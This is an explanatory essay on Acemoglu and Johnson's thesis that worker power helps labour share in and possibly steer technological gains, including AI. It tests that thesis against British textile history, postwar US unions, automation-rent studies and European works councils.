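# Acemoglu and Johnson on worker power as a way to steer AI

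## Why do Acemoglu and Johnson think better technology does not automatically raise wages?

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson are economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who study how institutions and technology affect prosperity. They shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson. Their book *Power and Progress* (2023) covers about a thousand years of technological change, from medieval windmills to artificial intelligence (AI). In it they argue that new technology raises ordinary people's living standards only if it makes workers more valuable to employers and workers have enough power to claim part of the gains. In February 2026, they and David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, turned this argument into policy proposals for AI.

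In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson reject the belief that workers automatically benefit when technology raises productivity. They call this belief the productivity bandwagon. In standard economics, workers who produce more are worth more to an employer, so firms try to hire more of them and bid up wages. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that people live far better now than before the Industrial Revolution and that technology made this possible, but they dispute that the gains arrive automatically. Their main counterexample is the handloom weavers of early industrial Britain, whose real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, as Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) show in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. "Productivity bandwagon" sometimes means the outcome in which workers do benefit, as in MIT Sloan's *What is a productivity bandwagon?*, where Acemoglu calls that outcome "conditional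 on the nature of technology and how production is organized".

### Average and marginal productivity

Average productivity is total output divided by the number of workers, while marginal productivity is the extra output a firm gets from one more worker. Headlines about productivity usually refer to the average, but employers deciding whether to hire consider marginal productivity. A warehouse with a fleet of robots and six attendants has very high output per worker, but a seventh attendant might add almost nothing.

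A simple identity connects the two:

wage = labour share × output per worker

The labour share is the fraction of income from production that goes to workers, so the equation is true by arithmetic. In a competitive market, firms keep hiring until the last worker adds only as much as he or she costs, which makes the wage equal to marginal productivity. The labour share is then the ratio of marginal to average productivity. If that ratio stays fixed, pay rises in step with output per worker, as the "productivity bandwagon" idea predicts.

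Many economic models assume a fixed ratio of marginal to average productivity. In the widely used Cobb-Douglas production function, Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where Y is output, K capital, L labour and A general efficiency, workers receive the fraction 1 − α of output whatever happens to A. Acemoglu and Johnson add that wages also follow productivity when production has constant returns to scale and firms can get as much capital as they want without its cost rising. Under those conditions, even automation, the use of machines or software for tasks that workers used to do, raises wages. Outside such cases, theory does not guarantee that wages follow productivity, and automation widens the gap between average and marginal productivity.

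Suppose output per worker is 100 and the labour share is 70%, so the wage is 70. Firms then automate some tasks. Output per worker rises 10% to 110, but the labour share falls to 60%, so the wage drops almost 6% to 66. At that labour share, output per worker would have to rise by more than 16.7% from its original level before the wage exceeded 70. Now suppose the automation is accompanied by new tasks, meaning work that did not exist before and that requires new human expertise. If these tasks bring the labour share back to 70% while output per worker stays at 110, the wage is 77.

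Mediocre automation can therefore be worse for workers than automation that raises productivity a lot. If output in the example had risen only to 102, the wage would have fallen to 61.2. Acemoglu and Johnson use the term "so-so automation" for technology that displaces workers but barely raises productivity. Their usual example is the self-checkout kiosk, where customers do the cashier's work. In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's 2023 interview *In Conversation with Daron Acemoglu*, Acemoglu gives another example, the automated phone system that replaces customer service staff and works badly. The firm makes a little more money, but its customers and former employees are worse off.

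Automation can also help workers indirectly. Lower costs may let a firm sell more and hire more people for the tasks that machines have not taken over, and richer customers may spend their money in other industries. How much this helps depends on how strongly demand responds to lower prices. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on new tasks. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) say that new tasks always raise both labour demand and the labour share. They broke down American industry data and traced the slow employment growth of the preceding three decades to faster displacement of workers, weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

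The long-run record fits this kind of balance better than it fits automation alone. The labour share rose in the United States for most of the twentieth century, as Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) point out in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. It should have fallen steadily since the late 1700s if machines had only taken tasks away. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 held jobs in specialties that did not exist in 1940. But between 1981 and 2016, labour's share fell from 74% to 46% of value added in US manufacturing and from 58% to 52% of national income.

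Under the identity, a fall from 58% to 52% cancels out productivity growth of about 11.5%, and American productivity grew by far more than that over those 35 years. So the falling national share cannot by itself account for the stagnant or falling real pay of many less educated workers. Most of the explanation must be which workers lost their tasks. Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, cites his estimate with Restrepo that 50 to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure since 1980 came from the uneven effects of automation on different groups.

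### Five types of technology

In the February 2026 paper, the three economists replace the contrast between automation and new tasks with a finer classification. They define pro-worker technologies, including pro-worker AI, as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They argue that expertise is well paid when it is both needed and rare. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but the guards earn about $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000, mainly because almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days.

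| Type of technology | Example | Value of expertise | Labour share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: workers get better at tasks they already do | Electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting: a machine gets better at its existing task | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change | Ambiguous |
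| Automating: machines take over workers' tasks | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-levelling: less expert workers can do experts' tasks | Pulse oximeter | Up for entrants, possibly down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating: novel work needs novel expertise | Ethernet, fibre optics, occupancy sensors | Up | Up | Unambiguously |

All five types of technology raise productivity. The two augmenting types can raise or lower wages, depending on what happens to prices. An electrician with a better tool wires more buildings, but earns less if the price of wiring falls faster than output rises. The pulse oximeter lets a medical technician read a patient's blood oxygen in seconds, a job that used to take a phlebotomist, a laboratory technician and a doctor or nurse. That is good for the technician and possibly bad for the others. Fibre optics and networked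 buildings, by contrast, required skills that hardly anyone had, so they did not undercut existing workers.

Three hypothetical AI tools for aircraft mechanics show how much a tool's effect on workers depends on its design. The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics in 2024, and their median pay was $79,000. The occupation has a demanding system of training and federal certification.

- The Aviation Maintenance Automator guides an untrained person through inspections and repairs by means of cameras and sensors on a hard hat. Airlines would have no reason to go on paying for skills they no longer needed, so mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them.
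- The AMT Assistant (the letters stand for the mechanics' job title) works with a trained mechanic. It analyses photographs and diagnostic data, recommends tests, fills in the paperwork and generates practice cases. Mechanics can take on rarer and harder faults with it. Novices also catch up with veterans sooner, which makes the tool partly expertise-levelling and a mixed blessing for the veterans.
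- AMT Liftoff retrains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, first in a simulator and then with live support on the job. Demand for this work is growing and almost nobody does it yet, so the newcomers take nothing from anyone.

Only Liftoff is pro-worker without qualification, and Acemoglu and colleagues admit that such cases may be rare. Calling new tasks "unambiguously" good for workers also depends partly on how new tasks are defined. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, most of them in warehousing and delivery. Acemoglu and colleagues class these as closer to "more work" than to "new work" because the skills were common and the pay was low. If badly paid new jobs don't count as new tasks, new tasks will look good for workers. The benefits also may not reach the people whom automation displaced. After 1980, much of the new work in the United States was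 professional, technical or managerial, while the work that disappeared was disproportionately in factories and offices. The 77 in the example is an average, and a laid-off machine operator may see none of it.

### Power as the second condition

The example so far assumed a competitive market, where nobody bargains over wages. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that when workers and firms do bargain, workers with little bargaining power can benefit little even from technology that favours them, because firms keep most of the gains.

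In the automated economy, output per worker is 110 and the labour share is 60%, so the wage is 66. If workers organise and win a 65% share, the wage rises to 71.5 with the same machines. This illustrates the sharing claim, that worker power gives workers a larger part of the gains from a given technology. The steering claim is that worker power changes which technologies firms develop and adopt. If it led firms to adopt technology that created new tasks, and the labour share returned to 70%, the wage would be 77.

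Acemoglu and Johnson make both claims, often together. In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth interview, Acemoglu says that workers in the early Industrial Revolution lacked the power to influence the direction of technology or to negotiate better pay and conditions. Someone can hold one claim without the other. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* blames slow wage growth on policies that weakened workers against employers, and argues that technology had little to do with it.

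Acemoglu and Johnson use "the direction of technology" to mean which kinds of innovation people pursue, in particular whether these replace workers or make them more valuable. They think it is influenced by bargaining inside firms and by politics, through taxes, subsidies and regulation. They also stress persuasion. For example, after his success with the Suez Canal, Ferdinand de Lesseps persuaded investors to back a similar canal at Panama, where some 22,000 people died. Today, they argue, the technology industry's vision of machines that match or exceed human abilities draws money and talent towards automation. Their remedy is countervailing power, the ability of unions, voters and civil society to check what owners and managers decide.

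Surveillance works against that remedy. An employer who can see everything an employee does has less need to motivate them with good pay or goodwill. The call-centre company Teleperformance, for example, has used AI in Colombia to analyse video from employees' homes. The software logs people as idle when they stop typing, and sends managers screenshots if it detects them eating at their desks. The same technology can serve quite different purposes. Acemoglu and colleagues compare an AI assistant that coaches cleaners through their tasks with the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the two differ little technically, and they do not know which approach employers will prefer.

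The sharing claim is well established in theory, since standard models of wage bargaining already imply it. The steering claim has less support. In the model in Acemoglu's Nobel lecture, developers weigh extra output against the cost of each kind of technology, and either subsidies or researchers' priorities, or "visions", can shift their choice towards capital. The model has no separate term for worker bargaining in that choice, though he notes that bargaining could be built into the framework.

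The same model supports leaving technology alone if nothing has distorted the choice of technology, because lump-sum transfers (payments that do not depend on what anyone earns) can then divide income more efficiently than a change in technology can. Acemoglu replies that governments have few such tools and that technology already favors automation too much. He also opposes the popular plan to let AI destroy jobs and then pay everybody a basic income. He doubts that such a promise would last politically, and he thinks people need to contribute to society and be seen to contribute.

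Acemoglu and Johnson therefore worry mostly about some people controlling others, with employers controlling staff and a few companies controlling the data and information on which democracy depends. They worry less about humans losing control of AI itself. In an essay of July 2026, which appeared in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), Acemoglu treated fears that AI will end civilisation as misplaced, and as a distraction from how people ought to build and use it. He still accepts that there is a technical problem. In a passage from the autumn, quoted by Gans (2026) in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, he called it obvious that current models do things at odds with human objectives, and then asked which humans, and whose objectives, people had in mind.

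## Does history show that worker power changed the course of technology?

History gives more support to the claim that worker power helps workers share in the gains from technology than to the claim that it changes which technology gets built. Acemoglu and Johnson's most detailed case is the early nineteenth-century British cotton industry, where workers had very little power and many of them did badly. In *Power and Progress* they contrast it with Britain after about 1850 and the United States after 1945, when workers had more power and did better. Neither contrast includes a clear example of workers getting employers to choose a different technology.

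### The handloom weavers

Making cotton cloth takes two main steps, spinning raw cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn into cloth. Inventors mechanised spinning first. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by 1795, according to Acemoglu and Johnson's 2024 paper. Weavers still worked at home on handlooms, and the plentiful, cheap yarn put them in great demand. In the best years, between about 1780 and 1800, a weaver may have earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Chapman's *The Lancashire Cotton Industry* (1904) quotes a description of muslin weavers around 1793 who delivered their work in top boots and ruffled shirts.

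Automation therefore at first raised the pay of workers at the next stage of production, but the gain did not last. In figures George Wood compiled in 1910, the average weekly pay of handloom weavers fell from 240 old pence (£1) in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while pay in cotton factories stayed close to 120. Weavers' real pay eventually fell to about a quarter of its golden-age level. A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income had bought an average of 281 pounds of basic food in 1797–1804, but only 103 pounds in 1818–25.

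Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' troubles helped to change the mind of David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics. In 1817 Ricardo rejected the economist John Barton's argument that machinery could reduce the demand for labour, and in 1819 he told the House of Commons that it did not. In 1821 he added a chapter on machinery to his *Principles of Political Economy*, where he wrote that his opinion had undergone "a considerable change". By then he had sat on a committee that heard evidence about poverty. He had also lived through the political crisis of August 1819, when the authorities in Manchester violently broke up a demonstration of perhaps 60,000 people in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. The timing is suggestive, but nobody has found a statement by Ricardo that the weavers changed his mind. His new chapter dealt only with the demand for labour, and he wrote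 little about power in the workplace.

Acemoglu and Johnson cite E. P. Thompson's history *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), which quotes a cotton spinner who described the Manchester mills during a strike in 1818. Employers locked workers in hot rooms until night and docked a quarter of a day's pay if they were a few minutes late. Starting at Stockport in 1802, the large employers had also agreed not to hire a man unless his last master had discharged him. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800, however, banned workers from joining together to raise wages. Fewer than one in ten men could vote before 1832, and during the wars with France Parliament scrapped older laws on apprenticeship and wages that had given workers some protection.

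The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, in a review on the Cato Institute's site, calls this kind of history one-sided. She argues that farms and workshops had long hours too, that every organisation watches its members, and that people had reasons for moving to the cities. These are fair points about hours and crowding, but Thompson was mainly concerned with who controlled the work. A family of weavers at home could decide when to stop and eat, and could talk or sing at the loom. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that this independence is partly why weavers stayed in the trade, even though by 1820 factory hands earned about 25% more. It can't be the main reason, because factories employed only 11,000 weavers in 1820, so there were few factory jobs to turn down.

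### How much of the fall did power looms cause?

Acemoglu and Johnson co-direct the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which published a summary of their paper. According to that summary, *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), the power loom spread through Britain between 1800 and 1820, and weavers' wages collapsed as a result. The paper's own figures fit this explanation poorly, at least for the early years.

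| Year | Handloom weavers | Factory weavers | Power looms | Weekly earnings of a weaving family near Colne, Lancashire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | Few | No figure | No figure |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 3,000 | 2,400 | 52 shillings (1814) |
| 1817 | 228,000 | 10,000 | No figure | 24 shillings |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 11,000 | 14,150 | 23 shillings |
| 1825 | 240,000 | 49,000 | No figure | 19 shillings |
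| 1833 | 213,000 | 75,000 | About 100,000 | 12 shillings |

By the mid-1820s a power loom could do the work of about seven and a half handlooms, but in the first decade of the century it was hardly faster than one. Even at the later speed, the 2,400 power looms of 1813 would have done the work of only 18,000 of the 212,000 handloom weavers. Yet average pay across the cotton industry fell from 200 pence in 1806 to 150 in 1815. If factory pay stayed near 120 pence, handloom weavers must have been earning about 165 by 1815, so more than half of the fall in their pay from 240 pence to 99 came before power looms could have had much effect.

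The family near Colne then lost almost half its earnings between 1814 and 1816, as the Napoleonic Wars ended. Power looms were still a doubtful investment. As late as 1819, the Manchester manufacturer John Kennedy, whom Chapman quotes, was unsure whether the labour they saved was worth the cost of power and machinery.

Crowding in the trade probably did more of the early harm. The number of handloom weavers more than doubled between 1788 and 1820, since plain weaving was easy to learn and a loom cost little. Demand could not keep growing at its earlier pace. Raw cotton imports rose by almost 320% between 1781 and 1791, but by only about 39% between 1801 and 1811. Weavers of coarse cloth around Oldham were already in distress in the early 1790s, while muslin weavers were still well enough off to travel by coach. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, weavers then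 responded to falling rates by working longer hours to make up their income, which put more cloth on the market, and small masters with little capital cut rates again.

War and population growth also hurt handloom weavers. British trade restrictions brought some industries almost to a standstill in 1811, grain was expensive, and the population of Great Britain grew from 10.5 million in 1801 to 18.1 million in 1841. Nobody can divide the fall in pay exactly among these causes, but the power loom looks like a minor cause before 1815 and a growing one afterward. By the 1830s it was destroying the weavers' trade, and only 3,000 of them remained in 1862.

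This weakens the weavers' story as an example of automation, but Acemoglu and Johnson can still defend much of their argument. Mechanised spinning had drawn people into weaving, and no other industry was growing fast enough to take them when weaving turned bad. The history fits their argument about power better. In 1808 weavers asked Parliament for a minimum wage, which many employers would have accepted, but Parliament never granted it. When 10,000 weavers went on strike in 1813, the authorities sent strikers to gaol, according to *The Industrial Revolution*. That supports the sharing claim, because weavers who could have enforced a minimum rate would probably have kept more of what cloth sold for, although some might have lost their work. But weavers' pay went on falling after Parliament repealed the Combination Acts in 1824, so the right to organise was not enough by itself.

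This history gives less support to the steering claim. Textile workers understood that different machines would affect them differently. In 1780 cotton spinners complained to a parliamentary committee that jennies, small spinning machines that people could use at home, belonged to the poor, while the patented factory machines belonged to the rich. In April 1826, according to the Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’*, weavers in east Lancashire spent four days destroying power looms. Neither effort stopped the factory machines. The failure of weak workers to change the technology is consistent with the steering claim, but it cannot show that stronger workers would have succeeded. Kennedy's doubts even suggest the opposite. A power loom saved less money when handloom weavers' wages were low, so a higher legal wage might have brought the machines in sooner.

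### Did other workers lose too?

Economists agree that the weavers' wages collapsed, but they disagree about wages in the rest of the economy. Their estimates of money wages are similar, so the disagreement is largely about prices, especially the price of bread. Robert Allen uses recorded prices for a standard loaf, whose quality was set by law. Gregory Clark calculates the price of bread from the price of wheat, because he suspects the quality of loaves fell. Clark finds that real wages rose 51% between 1815 and 1851, compared with 25% for Allen and 21% for Charles Feinstein.

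Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda start from farm wages instead. They find that real wages rose only 8% between 1770 and 1833 using Allen's prices, or 13% using Clark's. Clark's own wage series rises 40% over those years, still only about half a percent a year. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's prices, and their case for using actual bread prices is reasonable. All sides agree that real wages barely grew before 1815 and grew steadily from the mid- or late 1830s.

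But slow wage growth doesn't prove that employers took the gains. The economics blogger Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Book review*, cites estimates by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts that real wages rose about 12% between 1770 and 1820 while output per worker rose about 16%. By those estimates, wages fell only 3 or 4% behind productivity, and the main problem was that productivity grew so slowly. Crafts also finds that profits took a much larger share of national income by 1860, but mostly at the expense of landowners, with labour's share little changed. City Journal's reviewer makes the same objection about labour's share, and it is a serious one. The cotton industry remains a good example of workers losing while productivity surged, but Acemoglu and Johnson have not shown that this happened across the whole economy.

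Smith also points out that China and Bangladesh industrialised with descendants of the same textile machines, and that their incomes rose fast. Acemoglu and Johnson's theory allows for this, but the comparison suggests that the power loom alone doesn't explain what happened to British wages.

McCloskey argues that competition eventually passes the gains to everyone, as high profits attract new firms and prices fall. Cotton cloth did get cheaper, but clothing made up only about 8% of working-class spending in Allen's index, so halving its price would have saved a weaver about 4% of his budget. McCloskey is right that the poor gained enormously over two centuries, and Acemoglu and Johnson accept this. They object that the first generations of workers waited so long to benefit. Scott Morton (2024), in *Can Massive Technological Progress Hurt Workers?*, describes their thesis as a radical one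 in which governance, rather than competition, determines whether technology benefits society. The weavers' experience is good evidence for that thesis, because competition among small masters helped to push their pay down.

Population is a harder problem for the theory. In the TLS (2023), Paul Seabright, an economist in Toulouse, disputes the book's claim that medieval elites kept most peasants from benefiting from new technology. Real wages in Western Europe rose substantially after the Black Death made labour scarce, and they fell again more than a century later because the population grew. Acemoglu and Johnson could correctly reply that scarcity gives workers bargaining power, but unions and voting rights do not provide that kind of power.

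### Britain after about 1850

Acemoglu and Johnson say Britain's experience changed because both technology and power changed. Railways and heavy industry created new tasks. Manufacturers adopted American methods based on standardised parts, which gave unskilled workers technical tasks. They also hired more people for design, repair and clerical work. Over the same period, more men gained the vote and unions won the right to bargain.

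The order of events weakens the claim that worker power steered technology. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, and real wages were growing steadily before 1840. Parliament did not give the vote to large numbers of urban working men until 1867, or put unions on a secure legal footing until 1871. So investors had chosen railways long before workers had much power. Even the American methods began for an ordinary business reason, to cope with a shortage of skilled labour.

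The evidence for the sharing claim is stronger. Thompson finds that organised workers won clear increases in real wages during a burst of union activity in 1832–34, and that the government, magistrates and employers then broke the unions. City Journal's reviewer doubts that unions can explain rising wages at all, because workers compete with other workers and not with employers. The crowding in handloom weaving fits this argument. But the Stockport agreement shows that employers did not always compete for workers, and where they don't, a union can raise pay.

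Technology may also have created worker power. Seabright agrees with Acemoglu and Johnson that factories and cities brought workers together, which made later activism possible. Thompson thinks the mills mattered less, because shoemakers, printers, weavers and other craftsmen led most early radical movements. Organised workers did not decide which machines to build in either account.

Critics also question the contrast between bad textile machines and good railways. City Journal's reviewer says that cheap cloth must have created jobs for merchants, dockers and mechanics. Smith asks why the telegraph counts as a technology that created tasks when it also replaced messengers. For weaving, the employment figures are a good answer to the critics, since there were 11,000 factory jobs in 1820 and 240,000 people at handlooms. For the later period, Acemoglu and Johnson's 2024 paper has no breakdown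 of British data like the one Acemoglu and Restrepo made for the United States. Without one, there is a risk of calling a technology good just because wages rose after it arrived. Issues in Science and Technology's *Economists Being Economists* adds that technologies grow out of many institutions, interests and beliefs, so it is hard to credit any one of them with the result.

### The United States since 1945

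The postwar United States should be the best test, because unions were strong, wages rose and firms were automating quickly. In a passage from *Power and Progress* that Smith quotes, Acemoglu and Johnson write that unions in the 1960s made training their central issue and demanded that employers teach workers to operate the new machinery.

That is good evidence that existing employees shared in the gains from the machines, since they got skilled jobs that employers might otherwise have given to other people. Smith objects that this is "very different from affecting the direction of innovation", because the unions were helping workers catch up with machines that companies had already chosen. A firm that has to train its staff might come to prefer machines that make good use of trained people, but the passage gives no example of a firm that did. Smith says he found no case in the book of a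 union or government pushing a company onto a different technological path for workers' benefit. Acemoglu and Johnson's 2024 paper gives no such case either. It says that bargaining power affects the direction of technology, but for this it cites their own earlier work, much of it theoretical.

Seabright notices a related inconsistency. The book says that technological change is never enough by itself to raise wages, but later attributes the good wages of the 1950s and 1960s to technology creating as many opportunities as it destroyed. The two statements are compatible if workers needed both helpful technology and strong unions. But the United States had both at the same time, so the period doesn't show how much each contributed, or whether the unions influenced the technology.

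Japan may come closer to supporting the claim that worker power can steer technology. Acemoglu and Johnson say that Japanese carmakers combined automation with new tasks and kept their workers, while American carmakers cut jobs. Smith replies that Japanese manufacturing wages have fallen since the early 1990s. That is a good reason to doubt that the workers gained much, but companies in the two countries could still have used similar machines in different ways. The argument still lacks evidence that pressure from workers caused the difference.

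Acemoglu and Johnson argue that the postwar arrangement broke down around 1980, as unions weakened and companies automated more without creating enough new tasks. Smith disputes part of this. He says that average hourly compensation, including benefits, has kept rising since 1973 and has largely kept pace with productivity. He also notes that Acemoglu and Restrepo found that industrial robots reduced jobs and wages but that investment in information technology in general did not. His figures are good evidence against the claim that American workers as a whole stopped gaining. They do not rule out losses among less educated workers, and Smith accepts that inequality rose.

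The timing of changes since 1980 is ambiguous evidence that worker power steers technology. Weaker unions may have let companies automate more, but automation may also have weakened unions by eliminating their members' jobs.

Smith would rather raise labour's share directly, through bargaining across whole industries, worker representation in company decisions and wage subsidies. He adds that such policies would also discourage entrepreneurs from inventing ways to cut labour costs, if entrepreneurs can foresee how an invention will affect workers. This seems right for wage subsidies, which make workers cheaper to employ. But bargaining for higher pay makes workers more expensive, which could give employers the same reason to buy machines that a minimum wage might have given the cotton masters.

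## Do stronger unions redirect technology or push firms to automate?

The main economic difficulty for the claim that worker power can steer AI is that higher pay gives firms an incentive to replace workers with machines, so worker power could push firms towards automation. American evidence on pay supports this concern. European evidence is more favourable to worker representatives, who often protect existing staff without reducing the number of robots. But few of these studies examine which technologies get developed.

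In their February 2026 paper, Acemoglu and colleagues concede that managers in conflict with a union may automate to depend less on its members, strengthen their own bargaining position and perhaps get rid of the union. The same managers would have reason to avoid pro-worker AI, since it makes the workforce harder to do without.

### Bargaining over pay and bargaining over machines

Suppose a firm pays a worker 30 for a job and she could earn 20 elsewhere. The extra 10 is a rent, meaning pay above what a worker could earn in the next best job. A machine could do her job for 25. If the firm buys it, the firm gains 5 and the worker loses 10, so society loses 5, because it spends 25 to replace a worker whose work is worth only 20 elsewhere. Without the rent, the firm would pay her 20 and have no reason to buy the machine.

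The result changes if the union bargains over the machine as well as over pay. It could accept a wage of 24 in return for a promise to keep the worker. The firm then saves 6, instead of the 5 it would save by installing the machine, and the worker loses 6 instead of 10. This kind of bargaining doesn't have to block useful machines. If the machine cost only 15, the firm would save 15 by installing it, so it could compensate the worker for her loss of 10 and still have 5 left.

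Bargaining could also change which technology the firm buys. Suppose the firm can buy a tool for 4 that lets the worker produce an extra 8. The table shows the cost of each choice after subtracting the extra output.

| Choice | Cost to the firm | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Worker at 30, no tool | 30 | 20 |
| Machine | 25 | 25 |
| Worker at 30, with tool | 26 | 16 |
| Worker at 27, with tool | 23 | 16 |

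With pay stuck at 30, the firm buys the machine, although the tool is much better for society. If the union accepts 27, the firm buys the tool, provided it trusts the union to keep to that wage. Once the firm has paid for the tool, the union could demand 30 again, and employing the worker would still be cheaper than buying the machine. A firm that expects this will buy the machine at the start. Economists call this problem hold-up, and it is a standard reason for thinking that unions discourage investment.

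### How much automation went after well-paid work?

The loss in the first half of the example is what Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, call rent dissipation. Their paper appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026. In their model, firms compare the cost of a machine with the full wage, including any rent, so well-paid tasks are the most tempting to automate. Automation is wasteful when

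cost of the worker to the firm > cost of the machine > value of the worker's output elsewhere

which in the example is 30 > 25 > 20. The model treats rents as fixed. Acemoglu and Restrepo make an exception for efficient bargaining, in which firms and workers settle employment along with pay, as they do in the second half of the example.

To measure rent dissipation, they divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and whether they were born abroad. They then estimated the share of each group's tasks that automation took over between 1980 and 2016. They based this on the falls in labour's share of income associated with robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery in 49 industries, and on which groups did the routine jobs in those industries.

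If firms automate well-paid tasks first, pay within an affected group should fall most for people fairly near the top, because those at the bottom have no rents to lose. Acemoglu and Restrepo found this pattern. When a group lost an extra 10 percentage points of its tasks, wages fell by about 16% in the lower part of the group and by 25–30% between its 70th and 90th percentiles.

They also checked whether automation moved people out of jobs that paid rents. They identified these jobs by pay differences between industries and occupations, by how much pay people lost after a layoff, and by how rarely people quit. Their central estimate is that the automated jobs had paid about 35% more than the workers' alternatives, with estimates ranging from 19% to about 45% depending on the method. Adjusting for unpleasant working conditions made little difference.

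They estimate that automation explains 52% of the growth in wage inequality between groups, and that lost rents account for 10 of those 52 percentage points. Automation would have raised the average real wage by about 4.5% over the whole period if no rents had been lost, but the loss of rents reduced that gain to 0.5%. They also estimate that lost rents cancelled 60–90% of the productivity gains from automation.

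The productivity estimate is much less secure than the finding that workers lost rents. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that automation cut the cost of a task by 30%. They take this figure from industrial robots and apply it to every kind of automation. Leaving aside knock-on effects between groups, rents of 35% and savings of 30% give an offset of 0.35 ÷ (1.35 × 0.30), or 86%. If the true savings were 50%, the offset would be 52%. They get their 60–90% range by varying the rents while keeping the savings at 30%.

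The study also covers rents of every kind, including those from licensing rules and from employers who pay well to motivate staff, so it can't show how much automation unions caused. It does show that high pay attracts automation, and industries with higher rents automated more. This is awkward support for the steering claim, since the technology worked against the workers who had done well. The steering claim depends on how labour institutions affect firms' incentives to adopt technologies that create new tasks or collaborate with workers, which Acemoglu and Restrepo leave to future research.

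High pay may affect inventors too. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite a study by David Hémous and colleagues, which found that higher wages from labour market reforms led to more automation. The study uses patents, which measure the direction of technology more directly than robot counts do.

A minimum wage might change which jobs firms automate. In the theoretical model in *Automation and Polarization* (Acemoglu and Loebbing, 2026), firms automate tasks of middling complexity when low-skilled workers' wages are low, because automating the simplest tasks would then save little. A minimum wage makes this pattern less likely, which implies that it could protect some mid-level work while exposing the simplest and worst-paid jobs to automation.

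### Employers can also move the work

An employer can avoid a union without automating, by closing the workplace. Wang and Young (2024), in *Unionization, Employer Opposition, and Establishment Closure*, studied about 27,000 union elections at private American workplaces between 1981 and 2005. They compared workplaces where the union won with workplaces where it lost, leaving out very lopsided votes. A union win cut a workplace's chance of surviving five years by 4 percentage points, from a baseline of 82%. In manufacturing, it cut the chance of surviving ten years by 8 points, while the effects in services were small.

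Higher costs alone don't seem to explain the closures. Less productive factories were no more likely to close after a union win. Over ten years, survival fell by 12 percentage points at factories whose owners had other sites and by 3 points at factories whose owners had none. Employment also grew faster for a while at the owners' other sites in the same industry, which suggests that owners moved production there. The effect was larger where the election had taken longer to arrange, a sign that the employer had resisted the union. Wang and Young admit that these employers may have correctly expected the union to be expensive.

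An earlier study of a similar number of workplaces, DiNardo and Lee's *The Impact of Unionization on Establishment Closure* (2002), compared unions that barely won votes with unions that barely lost and found little or no effect on workplace survival. Wang and Young think their better data on closures may explain the difference, and they point to evidence that the parties manipulate very close votes. Their case is fairly persuasive, but neither study measures technology. Wang and Young's study adds the possibility that a hostile employer will leave before any bargaining over machines takes place.

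### Works councils in Europe

German works councils are almost the reverse of the union in the first half of the example. Employees elect them, and they have strong rights over dismissals, working hours and monitoring, but they cannot bargain directly over wages. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) followed 17,721 production workers in 718 plants and compared workers in plants that adopted their first robots between 2015 and 2018 with similar workers in plants without robots.

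Robots made workers about 4 percentage points more likely to stay in their jobs in plants with a works council, but not in plants without one. With a council, workers in routine manual jobs also avoided pay cuts, which left them about 3.5% better off than they would have been without one. The extra job security appeared only where employers could easily find replacements, presumably because other employers wanted to keep their staff anyway. These results are good evidence for the sharing claim, at least for people who already had jobs. Plants with councils hired fewer new people around the time the robots arrived, so protecting existing workers may have left fewer jobs for outsiders.

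Findeisen and colleagues also have rare evidence on the type of technology, from 187 plants with robots. Plants with and without councils had about the same number of robots per worker, but the share of robots that worked behind safety fences was 17 percentage points higher in plants with councils. Fenced robots are typically large, productive machines. Cheap robots, which are more likely to work alongside people, seemed to be less common there, although that difference could be due to chance.

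So the councils may have influenced which robots firms chose, but not obviously towards machines that collaborate with workers. The pattern fits a different benefit, that firms skip so-so automation when dismissing people is difficult. Plants with councils produced about 12% more per worker than plants without them before adopting robots, and about 30% more afterward. They also trained a larger share of their staff, by a gap that rose from 5 percentage points to almost 15 while the robots were arriving, then fell to 7. Findeisen and colleagues warn that these comparisons between plants do not prove that the councils caused the differences.

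Evidence from other countries mostly concerns how much technology firms use. In *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023) used a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces and found that those with employee representatives used more robots and more advanced digital tools, such as data analytics. Successful firms may be more likely to have both representatives and technology, so the researchers also looked at Italy, where workers can set up a representative body in firms with more than 15 employees. Around that threshold, representation raised purchases of digital tools by 6 percentage points and had no clear effect on robots, though the results depended on how they set up the analysis. Representation was also associated with more training. The different results for robots and digital tools hint that representation affects the direction of technology,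 but digital tools can monitor or replace workers as well as help them.

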